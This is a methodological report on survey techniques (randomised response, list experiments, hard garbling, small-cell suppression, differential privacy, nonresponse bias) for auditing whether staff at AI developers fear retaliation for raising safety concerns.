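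Loyalty to a mission could make employees more or less willing to report fear of retaliation. An employee who thinks her company is more careful than its rivals may not want to give critics a bad survey result. Another, who joined to prevent a catastrophe, may be unusually willing to admit that she is afraid, or may overstate her fear to get the company to change.

Worry about confidentiality agreements or lawsuits would mostly lead employees to choose "don't know" or skip the question. It might affect answers about specific events more than answers about how comfortable they feel.

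An employee with a grievance, such as being passed over for promotion or having her advice against releasing a model ignored, may claim to fear retaliation when she doesn't. But retaliation also causes grievances, so an auditor who discounts the answers of disgruntled employees could be discounting the people who know most about retaliation.

Indirect questioning, which estimates how common a sensitive answer is without revealing any one person's answer, mainly reduces employees' fear of being traced. It doesn't remove the incentive to answer falsely for an engineer who wants the company to look good, because these methods still estimate the company's total. It may also make false complaints easier, because nobody can hold the people who make them to account.

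### Randomised response

Warner proposed the oldest of these methods in 1965. *Optimal Differentially Private Mechanisms for Randomised Response* (2016) describes it with a spinner that the respondent spins in private. At an AI developer, it could work like this:

1. The spinner points to statement A with probability p and to statement B otherwise. Statement A is "I would fear retaliation if I took a safety concern over my manager's head." Statement B is "I would not fear retaliation" in the same situation.
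2. The respondent truthfully answers "yes" or "no" to the statement she got, without telling anyone which one it was.
3. The analyst counts the "yes" answers and works backwards to the share of people who are afraid.

If π is the true share who are afraid, the expected share of "yes" answers, λ, is:

λ = p × π + (1 − p) × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives the estimator:

estimated π = (observed λ − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

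Suppose 400 people respond, 80 of them (20%) are afraid and p is 0.75. On average, 60 of the 80 get statement A and say "yes". Of the 320 who are not afraid, 80 get statement B and also say "yes". The analyst sees 140 "yes" answers, or 35%, and calculates (0.35 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.20.

Only 60 of the 140 people who answered "yes" are afraid. That is 43%, compared with 20% of all employees, so a "yes" is evidence of fear but well short of proof. A "no" doesn't prove that someone is unafraid either, because 20 of the 260 people who gave that answer are afraid.

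The variance of the estimate for n respondents has two parts:

variance = π(1 − π) / n + p(1 − p) / (n(2p − 1)²)

The first part is the variance a direct question would have. The second comes from the spinner and is almost five times as large here (0.0019 against 0.0004). Moving p closer to 0.5 protects respondents better but increases the second part. At 0.5, a "yes" would contain no information and the estimator would divide by zero.

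The method's main weakness is that it depends on respondents following the instructions. A nervous employee may say "no" whatever the spinner shows, because "no" sounds safer. If 20 of the 140 people who should say "yes" said "no" instead, the estimate would fall from 20% to 10%. If all 140 did, it would be −50%.

The crosswise model is designed to remove the safe-sounding answer. It pairs the sensitive statement with a harmless one whose frequency the analyst knows, such as "My mother was born in January, February or March." The respondent says only whether her answers to the two are the same or different. The arithmetic is the same as in Warner's method, with the mother's birthday replacing the spinner.

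Neither answer looks incriminating, but people who find the question confusing may tick one at random, which pulls the estimate towards 50%. If a tenth of respondents did so, a true rate of 20% would appear as 23%, and a true rate of 2% would appear as almost 7%. These false positives are easy to mistake for success, because more honest answers would also be expected to raise the estimate.

### List experiments

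In a list experiment, also called the item count technique, respondents say how many statements on a list are true of them but not which ones. *The association between Marital Locus of Control and break-up intentions* (2023) describes the usual design. The researcher randomly divides the sample into two groups. One group gets a list of harmless statements, and the other gets the same list plus the sensitive one. Random assignment should make the groups alike in other respects, so the difference between their average counts estimates the share for whom the sensitive statement is true:

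estimated π = average count with the sensitive statement − average count without it

If staff at an AI developer who saw four harmless statements said that 2.0 applied to them on average, and staff whose list also included fear of retaliation said 2.2, the estimate would be that 20% fear retaliation. Besides random assignment, this estimate relies on people counting the sensitive statement honestly and on its presence not changing how they count the others.

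The protection disappears at the ends of the scale. *Confidence interval for the sensitive fraction in Item Count Technique model* (2024) explains that someone who says all the statements are true has admitted the sensitive one. A frightened engineer to whom every statement applies may answer 4 instead of 5. This ceiling effect lowers the estimate. The floor effect occurs at the other end. If only the sensitive statement applies to her, her honest answer is 1, and she may worry that a colleague who knows her will guess which statement she counted. A count of 0 reveals that an employee is not afraid, which does no harm here but would matter if "no" were the sensitive answer.

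Designers try to avoid both effects by choosing harmless statements that are seldom all true or all false of the same person. They can then check how many people gave the lowest or highest possible count. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 5.1% of the answers to one list without the sensitive item, and 4.4% of the answers to another, were the maximum count. If those people had seen the sensitive item and it had been true of them, their count would have revealed it. *Understanding Labor Market Discrimination Against Transgender People* (2022) also checked for people who rushed and people who gave the same number for every list, since both may have been paying little attention.

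Unlike an outside pollster, an employer knows when each employee joined, which team she works on and perhaps how she travels to work. If the harmless statements are about such things, someone with her personnel file and her count could work out whether she counted the sensitive statement. The harmless statements should therefore be about things the company doesn't know, such as whether she read a novel last month.

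### Hard garbling

Hard garbling moves the randomness from the respondent to the survey system. The respondent answers a direct question, and the system records every "yes" as "yes" but changes a randomly chosen share of the "no" answers to "yes". Nobody who sees a recorded "yes" can tell whether it came from the respondent or the system.

If the system changes each "no" with probability g, the analyst can estimate the true share as follows:

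estimated π = (share recorded as "yes" − g) / (1 − g)

Suppose 80 of 400 respondents are afraid and g is 0.2. The system changes about 64 of the 320 "no" answers to "yes", so it records about 144 people, or 36%, as saying "yes". The estimated share who are afraid is (0.36 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.20.

In this example, 56% of the people recorded as "yes" are afraid, compared with 43% under Warner's method. The protection is stronger when fewer people admit to fear. If only 5% did, there would be a 21% chance that an employee recorded as "yes" had admitted to it.

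Hard garbling has an advantage over randomised response where people are reluctant to cooperate. Under randomised response, cautious employees who are not afraid may still refuse to say "yes" when the spinner tells them to. The remaining "yes" answers then come mostly from people who mean them, and those people lose their deniability. Under hard garbling, employees can't remove that deniability by refusing, because the system produces "yes" answers even if nobody gives one.

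Hard garbling requires respondents to trust that the software really changes some answers and doesn't keep the originals, whereas an engineer using a spinner controls the randomization herself. Staff at an AI developer are better equipped than most respondents to question this and to check it. The survey firm could let them inspect the code and have it change answers on the respondent's own device, so that the original answer never leaves the device.

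Boudreau and colleagues describe a more precise variant called blocked garbling. The system decides in advance that exactly 80 of the 400 respondents will count as "yes" whatever they say, instead of leaving each answer to chance. The analyst then knows how many answers were preset and has less random variation to allow for. But respondents are less protected if the data leak, because anyone with the list of preset respondents would know that every other recorded "yes" was real.

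### The cost in precision

The table compares the methods, assuming that 20% of respondents fear retaliation and everyone follows the instructions honestly. Each figure is the margin of error at 95% confidence, in percentage points.

| Method | 400 respondents | 30 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | ±3.9 | ±14 |
| Hard garbling, exactly 20% of answers preset | ±4.4 | ±16 |
| Hard garbling, each "no" changed with probability 0.2 | ±5.9 | ±21 |
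| Warner's method, p = 0.75 | ±9.3 | ±34 |
| List experiment | ±19.6 | ±72 |

For the list experiment, the table assumes two equal groups whose counts each have a variance of 1. Four unrelated harmless statements, each true of half the staff, would produce that variance. Well-chosen statements can lower the variance. Researchers can also run a double list experiment, in which everyone answers two lists, only one of which includes the sensitive statement. If the errors in the two lists were unrelated, this design would narrow the interval for 400 people to about ±14 points.

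Warner's method would need about 2,300 respondents, and the simple list experiment about 10,000, to match the precision of a direct question put to 400 people. Few AI developers have that many employees, let alone that many who work on safety.

A team of 30 is too small for either method. If six members were afraid, Warner's method would give an interval from about −14% to 54%, which is compatible with anything from nobody to half the team being afraid. Even if all 30 responded, the spinner alone would add about 31 points of uncertainty either way, whereas a direct question would give the exact number who said "yes". The list experiment's interval is wider than the range of plausible answers.

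Direct questions can give precise but wrong estimates, however. If 20% of employees are frightened and half of them deny it when asked directly, a survey of 400 people would give about 10%, with an interval from 7% to 13% that excludes the true figure. Blair and colleagues describe the choice between direct and indirect questions as a trade-off between bias and variance. One way to weigh the two is by average squared error, which includes both. With 400 respondents, Warner's method has a smaller error than a direct question only if more than about 22% of frightened employees would lie when asked directly. The threshold is about 50% for a list experiment and about 5% for blocked hard garbling.

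With 30 respondents, Warner's method is better than a direct question only if more than about 85% of frightened employees would lie when asked directly. A simple list experiment is worse than a direct question even if all of them would lie. Blocked hard garbling is better if more than about a quarter would lie, although an interval of ±16 points supports only a weak conclusion. These comparisons are the best case for the indirect methods, because they assume that everyone answers honestly under them.

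### Hard garbling at a garment maker

The Bangladesh study by Boudreau and colleagues is a rare test of hard garbling with real employees. It took place at two plants of a large clothing manufacturer whose senior managers wanted to know how supervisors treated workers. Interviewers from a Bangladeshi university institute telephoned workers outside working hours and surveyed 2,245 of them, 63% of those they tried to recruit. They asked each worker whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year.

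The researchers randomly assigned workers to a direct question or to hard garbling at a rate of 20%. Interviewers told workers in the garbling group that the system would record at least one in five responses as "yes", so nobody who said "yes" would be alone. The researchers also varied whether the interviewer first chatted with the worker to build rapport, and whether the survey asked about the worker's team and supervisor.

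| | Direct question, no added protection | Increase with hard garbling |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | 4.5 points |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 points |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 points |

Reports of physical harassment rose by 290% and reports of sexual harassment by 271%. These percentages are imprecise because, of the roughly 390 workers in the comparison group, only about six reported physical harassment and about seven reported sexual harassment. For physical harassment, the standard error implies a 95% interval of about 2 to 7 percentage points, so the relative increase could plausibly be between 130% and 440%. The increase in percentage points is safer to quote.

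Building rapport had no clear effect on average. It may have encouraged women to report and discouraged men, perhaps because all the interviewers were women. Hard garbling increased men's reports of threats by about 12 points but women's by only about 3.

Confusion about the method could also explain the higher numbers. Before the sensitive questions, the interviewers asked workers in the garbling group two questions to check that they understood the method, and about 9% got at least one wrong. Boudreau and colleagues recalculated the results as if the system had recorded "no" for every worker who got one wrong. The increases shrank to between 3.6 and 3.8 points but remained statistically significant.

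The wording may also have reassured people in general, since it promised that the system made it safe to report an issue. If so, workers in the garbling group should have been more candid about everything. But when the interviewers then asked everyone directly whether their supervisor had obstructed a request for leave, the two groups gave similar answers. The researchers accept that this isn't conclusive and suggest testing the same wording with a garbling rate of only 1 in 100, which would offer almost no protection.

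*Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (Boudreau, 2026) is the registration for a larger trial with a target of 5,377 workers at several Bangladeshi factories. The trial compares garbling rates and asks workers which method they prefer. It also asks about fatal accidents, where the researchers expect garbling to have no effect on answers.

False accusations are harder to rule out because nobody had an independent record of who had been harassed. Ambitious workers might use garbling as cover to falsely accuse a supervisor whose job they want. Boudreau and colleagues checked for this by comparing workers with at least eight years of schooling, the factories' informal requirement for supervisors, with those who had less. They found no consistent difference. Staff at an AI developer could be more tempted to make false accusations, because they may want to stop a release as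 well as remove a manager.

The researchers also had to discard all 101 interviews conducted by one interviewer, who had not followed the procedure for entering answers. An online survey would avoid this problem.

The evidence supports trying hard garbling elsewhere, but garment workers and AI engineers are in very different situations. The garment workers reported what a supervisor had done to them, whereas an AI developer's survey would mostly ask what employees fear might happen. Engineers can also leave for a rival more easily than most garment workers can leave their jobs, so they may have less reason to hide their answers.

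### Validation of the other methods

The evidence on randomised response is mixed. Meisters and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found it useful. Boudreau and colleagues cite a 2016 validation study by Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro as evidence that it outperforms direct questions in large one-off surveys. But they also cite Chuang and colleagues (2020), who found that many people in both randomised response surveys and list experiments ignored the instructions and gave the least sensitive answer.

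Researchers who compare survey methods usually assume that the highest estimate is the most accurate, because people are more likely to hide an embarrassing fact than to invent one. Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, tested this assumption by letting people cheat in dice games and comparing what they later admitted with what they had done. None of the indirect techniques they tried did better overall than a direct question. The crosswise model produced fewer false denials, but it also counted more people who had not cheated as cheats. Someone who compared only the totals would have concluded that the method made people more honest.

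Cheating in an online game carries little risk, so a direct question may work unusually well there. People who fear for their careers have more reason to lie, which could favour indirect methods. But indirect methods would still produce false positives, because confused people give random answers whatever the subject.

Blair and colleagues combined thirty years of list experiments and compared them with direct questions. They found that sensitivity bias was typically below 10 percentage points, and close to zero on some topics. A bias of that size would be hard to detect in a list experiment with 400 people. Much of this research concerns political behaviour and attitudes, where respondents seldom fear their employer, so the bias could be larger in a workplace survey about retaliation.

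*Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2024) reports laboratory experiments on surveys in organisations where people fear retaliation. In theory, randomised response should do no better there than a direct question, since people who fear punishment will ignore the spinner that tells them how to answer. Hard garbling, which randomly alters the recorded answers, should do better. In the experiments, hard garbling did beat direct questions, but randomised response also worked better than predicted. False accusations caused a small but persistent bias. Participants' behaviour moved closer to the theory when they could learn from other people's experience.

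This last result matters for a survey that a company repeats every year. Randomised response may work the first time but fail once employees talk to each other and agree that "no" is always the safe answer. In an earlier version of the paper, Chassang and Zehnder (2019) concluded that organisations can't use randomised response systematically, while hard garbling should keep working.

### Choosing a method for an audit

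For most audit questions, an anonymous direct survey is better than an indirect method. It lets the auditor see the full range of answers, compare items and ask people what happened after they raised a concern. Indirect methods estimate only how common an answer is in a group, so the auditor cannot calculate how closely a team's members agree. The auditor also cannot follow a "yes" with "Whom did you tell?" without revealing whose "yes" was truthful.

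Garbled answers also rule out some useful follow-up. An auditor may have agreed to interview a whole team if anyone on it reports fear of going over a manager's head. With hard garbling, almost every team would have a recorded "yes", so the auditor would have to interview almost all of them. Garbled answers can justify a closer look at a division or a change in how the company trains its managers, but not disciplining a particular manager.

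Hard garbling is worth considering for a question with a clear "yes" or "no" answer that staff have good reason to fear giving, such as "Has anyone here punished you for raising a safety concern in the past year?" The group should have at least a few hundred respondents, and employees should trust whoever runs the survey or be able to check the software. Randomised response is a fallback for a one-off survey where that trust is missing, because each person controls her own spinner. The crosswise model is a poor choice when the true rate may be low, since a few careless answers can make it look as if there is a problem when there isn't. List experiments need more people than most AI developers could supply.

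An auditor can test whether fear is distorting a direct survey by asking a random half of respondents one sensitive question directly and the other half the same question with blocked hard garbling. With 400 respondents, if 20% are afraid but half of these deny it when asked directly, the two estimates would differ by about 10 points, with a margin of error of about 7.5 points. A gap that large would be a reason to doubt the survey's other reassuring answers. A small gap would be less informative, because employees may distrust both versions equally or want the company to look good in either.

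In a team of 30 or fewer, private interviews are usually more useful than a more elaborate questionnaire. In an interview, an engineer can ask who will see her answers and what will happen next, then decide how much to say. If she won't talk to an interviewer either, the auditor can still use test logs and release records, which don't depend on whether she admits she is afraid.

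## How small can a reported group be before individuals are exposed?

Survey results can expose someone even if nobody recorded any names. In evidence to a parliamentary committee on the British civil service's staff survey, the Office for National Statistics described protections ranging from removing the links between answers and people to making sure the analysis doesn't reveal who they are. For the latter, large surveys rely mainly on a minimum reporting size, the smallest number of respondents for which they show a group's results.

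### Why so many surveys use ten

The NHS Staff Survey's *Guidance for Contractors 2026* (2026) tells the firms that run the survey to withhold results for any group with nine or fewer responses, because readers might identify individuals in small groups and because results based on so few people are unreliable.

The UK Civil Service People Survey uses the same number but applies it to each question. According to the Cabinet Office's *Privacy notice*, the survey reports a result only where at least 10 people have answered the same question. If two people in a team of eleven skip a question about going over their manager's head, that result is withheld while the team's other scores are still reported. An auditor should ask about such a gap, because people may be most likely to skip the questions that worry them.

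The US Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey also used a minimum of ten. NIH's *How the Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey (FEVS) Stays Confidential* (2019), a leaflet for staff of the National Institutes of Health, shows agencies receiving answers grouped into work units of ten. In its 2024 results, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM, 2024) listed agencies with fewer than ten completed surveys only as "<10". OPM has since stopped running the survey. Under its *Annual Employee Survey Administration Requirements 2026 and Beyond* (2026), agencies must run their own surveys and may choose their methodology, so their minimums may start to differ.

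The minimum of ten is a convention. British government statisticians usually accept three for household surveys, according to the Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026). In a group of two, each person can subtract her own answer from the total to find the other's. In a group of three, she would also need to know a second person's answer, and the statisticians assume that respondents can identify at most one other. They warn that this may not hold for pupils who fill in a questionnaire in the same room. A team at an AI developer resembles a school class more than a random sample of households. A household survey also typically reaches less than 1% of the population, so outsiders seldom know whether a particular person took part, whereas a staff survey usually invites everyone. The Government Analysis Function recommends treating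 a survey like a census if it covers a large share of a group.

Other surveys set a higher minimum. Best Places to Work's *2025 Public Service Viewpoint Survey Methodology* describes a survey of US federal staff that left out agencies with fewer than 30 respondents. The survey had 11,083 usable responses from across the government, so this minimum was probably intended more to make each agency's results representative than to protect privacy.

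A minimum group size is meant to prevent both imprecise results and the exposure of individuals, and an auditor should consider these purposes separately. A result from six people is too imprecise to rank their team against others, but it still matters if one of them reports being afraid. Imprecision is therefore a weak reason to withhold the result from an auditor. The team's manager, however, might work out who gave which answer, which is a strong reason to withhold it from them. If the company uses commercial survey software, the auditor should also find out who can change the minimum group size and whether anyone lowered it after the answers came in.

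### How groups above the minimum expose people

Suppose the engineer who suspects that colleagues shortened a safety test is on a team with 12 respondents and is the only one who joined in the past year. The company reports that 9 of the 12 agree that they can question a test. In another table, it reports that 9 of the 11 with more than a year's service agree. Both groups are above the minimum of ten, but anyone who knows who the newcomer is can subtract the second set of counts from the first and see that she did not agree.

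Statisticians call this disclosure by differencing. Publishing only percentages wouldn't prevent it, because 75% of 12 people and 82% of 11 people can each only mean 9 people. Averages can reveal the person's exact answer. If the team averages 3.75 on a five-point scale and the longer-serving members average 3.91, their answers add up to 45 and 43, so the engineer answered 2, "disagree".

The two figures can expose someone even if the company publishes one this year and releases the other later in response to a request. A dashboard that updates while the survey is open has the same weakness. If eleven people have answered by Monday and the engineer answers on Tuesday, the change in the score reveals her answer. The company should therefore release no results until the survey has closed.

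Readers can also use totals to recover a result that the company withheld. The Welsh Government's *Glossary of main terms* explains that in the 2021 People Survey, groups of fewer than ten did not get their own results but still counted towards the scores of the larger units above them. Suppose a department has teams with 20, 18 and 7 respondents. The company reports that 33 of the 45 respondents agree with an item, including 16 in the team of 20 and 15 in the team of 18, but withholds the smallest team's result. Since 33 − 16 − 15 = 2, readers can work out that only two of the seven agree.

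A unanimous result reveals everyone's answer without any subtraction. If all ten members of a team disagree that they can question a test, their manager knows how each of them answered. If nine of the ten disagree, the person who agreed knows how all the others answered, and a manager who assumes that any given member disagreed will be right nine times out of ten. People are better protected when some of their colleagues don't respond. If ten of fourteen respond and all disagree, each of the fourteen can claim not to have responded. A high response rate makes the survey better evidence but removes some of this protection.

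Combining several characteristics can produce tiny groups. If a company divides its 280 survey respondents by eight job functions, four offices, three length-of-service bands and two genders, there are 192 possible combinations, with an average of about 1.5 people in each. The NHS Staff Survey Coordination Centre's dashboards offer 20 background variables, including length of service, but readers can apply only one at a time to an organisation's results and two at a time to the national results. Such limits protect the published tables but not the raw responses, which record all of each person's characteristics together.

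### What comments give away

NHS contractors must, at a minimum, remove names, dates of birth, ID numbers, addresses, email addresses and phone numbers before they pass comments to an employer. If an engineer writes that her team cut a cyberattack test from ten days to four, her comment contains none of these details, but it still narrows down who could have written it to the few people who knew.

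NHS contractors may break comments down by site or department only where the subgroup has at least nine comments, and they must ensure nobody can trace a comment to a group of fewer than ten staff. The civil service doesn't apply its minimum of ten to comments. The survey manager in each organisation decides who can read the comments, and the Cabinet Office advises staff not to write anything that might identify them.

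Writing style is another clue to who wrote a comment, and language models could make it much easier to use. An AI developer has years of its employees' messages, documents and code reviews, and models that can compare them with an anonymous comment. Picking the most likely author from a team of twelve is far easier than finding one on the open internet. Even an unreliable match could do harm, because a manager looking for someone to blame may accept a plausible suspect who didn't write the comment.

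The survey firm can reduce this risk by reporting only the themes of the comments or by paraphrasing them, as the AI Whistleblower Initiative did with some of its responses. Paraphrasing hides the engineer's writing style but still reveals that someone cut the test from ten days to four. The company also has to consider which tools process the comments. The Cabinet Office tells civil servants that its survey supplier may use AI tools to help analyse their responses. An AI developer shouldn't use its own models for this if colleagues could read the logs.

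### Defences for published results

The UK Health Security Agency's *Data management in official statistics policy* uses suppression, which means withholding figures, when neither redesigning a table nor rounding would make it safe. Redesigning usually means using broader groups. The engineer's company could replace "under one year" with "under three years", which might cover four people on her team. Readers could then subtract to find a total for four people instead of one person's answer, but four is still below the minimum. The company should therefore apply the minimum to every group whose results readers can work out, as well as to those it publishes. Under this rule, a team with fewer than 20 respondents can't be split, because at least one part would have fewer than ten.

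Complementary suppression, also called secondary suppression, hides a second result so that nobody can calculate the first. In the department with three teams, the company would withhold the results for both the team of 18 and the team of seven. Readers could still work out that 17 of those 25 people agree, but the number from the team of seven could be anything from zero to seven. The British rail regulator ORR used primary and secondary suppression for sensitive questions in its 2024 staff survey when combined response counts were below ten.

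The drawback is that the team of 18 loses a result that would have been safe to publish on its own. If managers choose which second team to hide, they could pick one because its score is embarrassing. The survey firm should follow a fixed rule, such as always hiding the next smallest team, and tell the auditor which results it withheld.

Rounding makes the figures that readers would subtract less precise. If the company rounds to the nearest ten percent, the 75% for the engineer's team and the 82% for its longer-serving members both become 80%. For the full team, 80% could mean 9 or 10 people, so readers can no longer be certain of her answer. But this protection depends partly on luck. If 8 people had agreed in each group instead of 9, both figures would have been 70%, which only 8 of 12 and 8 of 11 can produce, so readers could again tell that she had not agreed. Rounding works much better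 for larger groups, because in groups this small most rounded percentages correspond to a single count.

A company can also pool results over time. If a team of six answers in two successive years, the pool contains twelve answers from six people, so the minimum group size should count people rather than answers. Pooling also obscures changes. If the team felt safe last year and became afraid under a new manager this year, the combined score would look mediocre, which fits neither year.

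### Adding noise

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one person from a published result, whatever else they already know. The analyst adds random noise to the result before publishing it. Let M be the procedure that adds the noise, and let D and D′ be two sets of answers that differ in only one person's answer. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results:

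P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

When ε is small, the company would be almost as likely to publish any given result if the engineer had answered differently. To protect a count, analysts commonly add a random number from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. This distribution is symmetrical and peaks at zero, so small errors are more likely than large ones.

Suppose four people in a team of ten agree that they can question a test, and ε is 1. If the random number added to the count is 1.3, the company publishes 5.3 out of 10, or 53%. If it is −2.1, the company publishes 19%. The published count will be wrong by more than one person about 37% of the time and by more than two people about 14% of the time. But with this much noise, a manager who initially thought the engineer equally likely to have agreed or not could become at most 73% sure of her answer, even if he knew the other nine answers.

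The table shows this limit for three values of ε. The margins of error are at 95% confidence and cover only the added noise.

| ε | Most certain the manager can become, starting from 50% | Margin for a team of 10 | Margin for 280 respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | ±15 points | ±0.5 points |
| 1 | 73% | ±30 points | ±1.1 points |
| 0.5 | 62% | ±60 points | ±2.1 points |

The noise hardly affects the company-wide result, but it can make a frightened team look comfortable. Each additional question makes the problem worse, because every published result that includes a person's answer reveals a little more about her. To keep the total ε at 1 across eight questions, the company could give each question an ε of 1/8, but the margin of error would then be about 24 people in a team of ten. Randomised response can provide the same kind of guarantee, but it is even less precise because it adds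 noise to every answer instead of once to the total.

The company must also generate the noise once and reuse it. If a dashboard added fresh noise every time someone opened it, a manager could reload the page repeatedly and average out the noise. Differential privacy is a reasonable way to publish figures for a company or a large division, but it can't make results for a small safety team both private and useful.

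### Anonymous and confidential surveys

None of these defences protects employees from the people who hold the raw responses. Those people can link answers to names if the survey is confidential, but not if it is anonymous. The NHS Staff Survey is confidential in this sense, although its guidance describes answers as "completely confidential and anonymous" (NHS Staff Survey, 2026). Employers give the contractor details such as each person's name, directorate and staff group, and the contractor can use a unique code to combine these with the answers. Employers cannot match the codes to people or see who has responded.

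This arrangement helps an audit because the firm can place every answer in the right team without asking respondents where they work, and can track who has completed the survey. With an anonymous open link, people may leave out their team, choose the wrong one or answer twice. But an anonymous survey leaves no list of names that a hacker, a court or a dishonest employee of the survey firm could obtain.

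Large surveys also differ in who sees individual records. NHS survey contractors must never give them to the employer, even without names. The Cabinet Office shares them with its survey suppliers and with a qualified analyst in the respondent's own organisation. An engineer might answer quite differently under these two rules. A company should tell staff before they answer who will see individual records, because calling a survey "anonymous" doesn't make that clear.

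A survey that doesn't collect names can still fall under data-protection law. The People Survey doesn't ask for names, but the Cabinet Office treats all its responses as personal data because, in a few cases, a combination of answers could identify someone. Under the UK GDPR, Britain's version of the EU's data-protection regulation, the Cabinet Office has to tell staff why it collects the data, who receives them and how long it keeps them. Its legal basis is that the survey serves a public task. A private AI developer would normally need a different basis, such as its legitimate interests. Questions about health, ethnicity or trade union membership need additional justification, and a survey about speaking up can usually omit them. Data-protection law does not restrict statistics that can no longer be related to an identifiable person, according to the Government Analysis Function.

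How long to keep responses is harder to decide. The Cabinet Office keeps them for 10 years before reviewing whether it still needs them, and it may disclose data in response to a court order. The NHS promises to delete all staff details after the survey. An auditor needs the individual answers for long enough to check the reported scores, but seldom needs the names. The survey firm could delete the link between names and answers soon after the survey closes and keep the answers until the audit is over.

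### When the team that matters is too small

Suppose a dozen people run a developer's dangerous-capability tests, and the survey reports results only for groups with at least ten responses. If three of them don't respond, whether because they are busy, afraid or discouraged by their manager, the report omits the whole team. At a response rate of 70%, a team needs about 15 members to produce ten responses. At the 41% that OPM recorded in its 2024 survey, it would need about 25.

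The minimum thus excludes the team whose answers the auditor most needs. Lowering it to five for everyone would include the team, but it would also show managers the answers of groups whose members they all know well. Employees are aware of this risk. During the 2024 federal survey, members of small subgroups were prominent among those who asked the help centre about confidentiality.

One solution is to let the auditor see results that the company can't. NHS rules are a partial precedent. If the employer explicitly consents, the main contractor may give individual records to a second firm that prepares reports, and that firm must follow the same rules on suppression and comments. An auditor with similar access could examine the twelve testers' answers while management saw only results for larger groups.

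Employees would then have to trust the auditor too, so the company must mention the auditor in its confidentiality promise before they answer. British government statisticians have a legal duty to keep the confidentiality promises they make in household surveys, and respondents can sue for damages if they don't. A company's promise may not have the same legal force, but staff are unlikely to be candid again if they learn that it shared their answers with someone it hadn't told them about. The auditor's conclusions can also reveal what the minimum group size was supposed to hide. If the auditor reports that the capability testers are afraid to speak up, management knows roughly how those twelve people answered. It would be safer to use the survey result to decide where to look and to base the published finding on test logs and release records.

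Grouping people by function damages trust less but loses detail. A combined "safety and security" group could hide a low score among the testers, just as a company average can. The company could instead combine testers from several offices, who do similar work and face similar pressures, although nobody could then tell which manager was responsible for a poor score. Either way, the company should settle on its groups before the survey. NHS organisations are not allowed to change their reporting groups once the survey has closed and contractors have submitted the data, which prevents them from merging a bad result into a larger group.

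Private interviews need no minimum group size, and the auditor can ask what happened to a particular concern. But the interviewer knows who is speaking, and twelve one-hour conversations don't produce a score the auditor can compare with the rest of the company's. Colleagues may also notice who was called in. If the auditor interviews the whole team every year, whatever its survey score, nobody can infer how anyone answered the survey from the fact that the interviews took place.

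## Who does not answer, and how far can that change the result?

In many large staff surveys, about half of the people invited do not answer. The company's score will look better than it should if an engineer who doubts a safety test skips the survey because she is afraid, but her absence may make no difference if she is just busy.

The response rate shows only how many people are missing. Nonresponse bias is the error that arises when those people differ from the respondents on the matter the survey measures. For any one question:

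bias = share who did not answer × (result among respondents − result among nonrespondents)

Suppose a developer surveys 1,000 staff, 600 answer, and 480 of those (80%) say they are comfortable raising concerns. The true share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 48%, if none of the 400 who did not answer are comfortable, to 88%, if all of them are. The width of this range always equals the share who did not answer, here 40 percentage points.

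| Share of nonrespondents who are comfortable | Share of all staff who are comfortable | Bias in the reported 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48% | +32 points |
| 40% | 64% | +16 points |
| 70% | 76% | +4 points |
| 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 100% | 88% | −8 points |

These bounds assume that everyone who answered did so honestly. An auditor can use them to test a particular claim. For example, it would be false that most staff are comfortable only if 20 or fewer of the 400 nonrespondents are, which is hard to believe. But fewer than 270 of them could easily be comfortable, and then the claim that at least three quarters of staff are comfortable would be false.

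An auditor can also work out the response rates that a scenario implies. In the 64% case, 640 employees are comfortable and 480 of them answered, a rate of 75%. Of the 360 who are not comfortable, 120 answered, or 33%. An auditor who finds it plausible that uneasy staff are less than half as likely to answer should take the 64% figure seriously. *Nonresponse in organizational surveying* uses simulations to find which combinations of attitudes and response patterns cause bias, then reverses the procedure to correct survey results. This correction depends on how well the analyst knows the link between attitudes and the chance of answering, which a company seldom knows.

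### Why a high response rate is weak reassurance

*The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias* (Groves and Peytcheva, 2008) combined 59 studies that had estimated the size of nonresponse bias, for example by following up people who had not answered. The National Academies summarise the result as very little correlation between the nonresponse rate and the bias. The studies were not specifically about employers' surveys, but the same could happen there, because the bias equals the nonresponse rate multiplied by the difference between those who answer and those who don't. A survey that 60% of staff answer has a bias of 2 points if the rest are 5 points less comfortable raising concerns, while one that 85% answer has a bias of 7.5 points if the rest are 50 points less comfortable.

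Reminders can even increase the bias. In the 64% case, suppose a reminder brings in another 100 people, all of whom are comfortable but had been too busy to answer. The response rate rises from 60% to 70%, and the reported share rises from 80% to 83%, further from the true share. A higher response rate is still useful because it narrows the bounds, but an auditor should ask who the extra respondents were.

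Nonresponse bias can also differ between questions within a survey. Staff who are too busy to respond may know about the company hotline as well as anyone else, so their absence may not bias a question about it. But agreement with "the company would investigate my concern" would be lower if the results included staff who skipped the survey because they think the company ignores its employees.

### Refusing and forgetting

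Rogelberg, Luong and colleagues (2000), in *Employee attitude surveys*, studied 194 employees from a wide variety of organisations. Those who said they would refuse a survey request were less committed to their organisation, less satisfied with their supervisors and more likely to intend to quit, though no less satisfied with their pay. They also had a lower opinion of how their organisation handled survey data, including whether it acted on the results. However, the study relied on what people said they would do, and many people who say they will answer a survey never do.

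Population profiling avoids this problem. Researchers start in a setting where nearly everyone completes a questionnaire, such as a training class, and weeks later send the same people a seemingly unrelated survey. They can compare those who answer it with those who don't. Rogelberg, Conway and colleagues used this method with 405 people in *Profiling active and passive nonrespondents to an organizational survey* (2003). They distinguished active nonrespondents, who never intended to answer, from passive ones, who said they would but didn't.

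Spitzmüller and Glenn's (2006) review, *Organizational survey response*, estimated that active nonrespondents make up about 10% to 15% of the people in such studies. Passive nonrespondents were far more common and had much the same attitudes towards their organisation as respondents. Active nonrespondents were less satisfied and thought their organisation treated people less fairly. When researchers emailed them to ask why they had not answered, those who replied expressed anger at the survey's sponsor.

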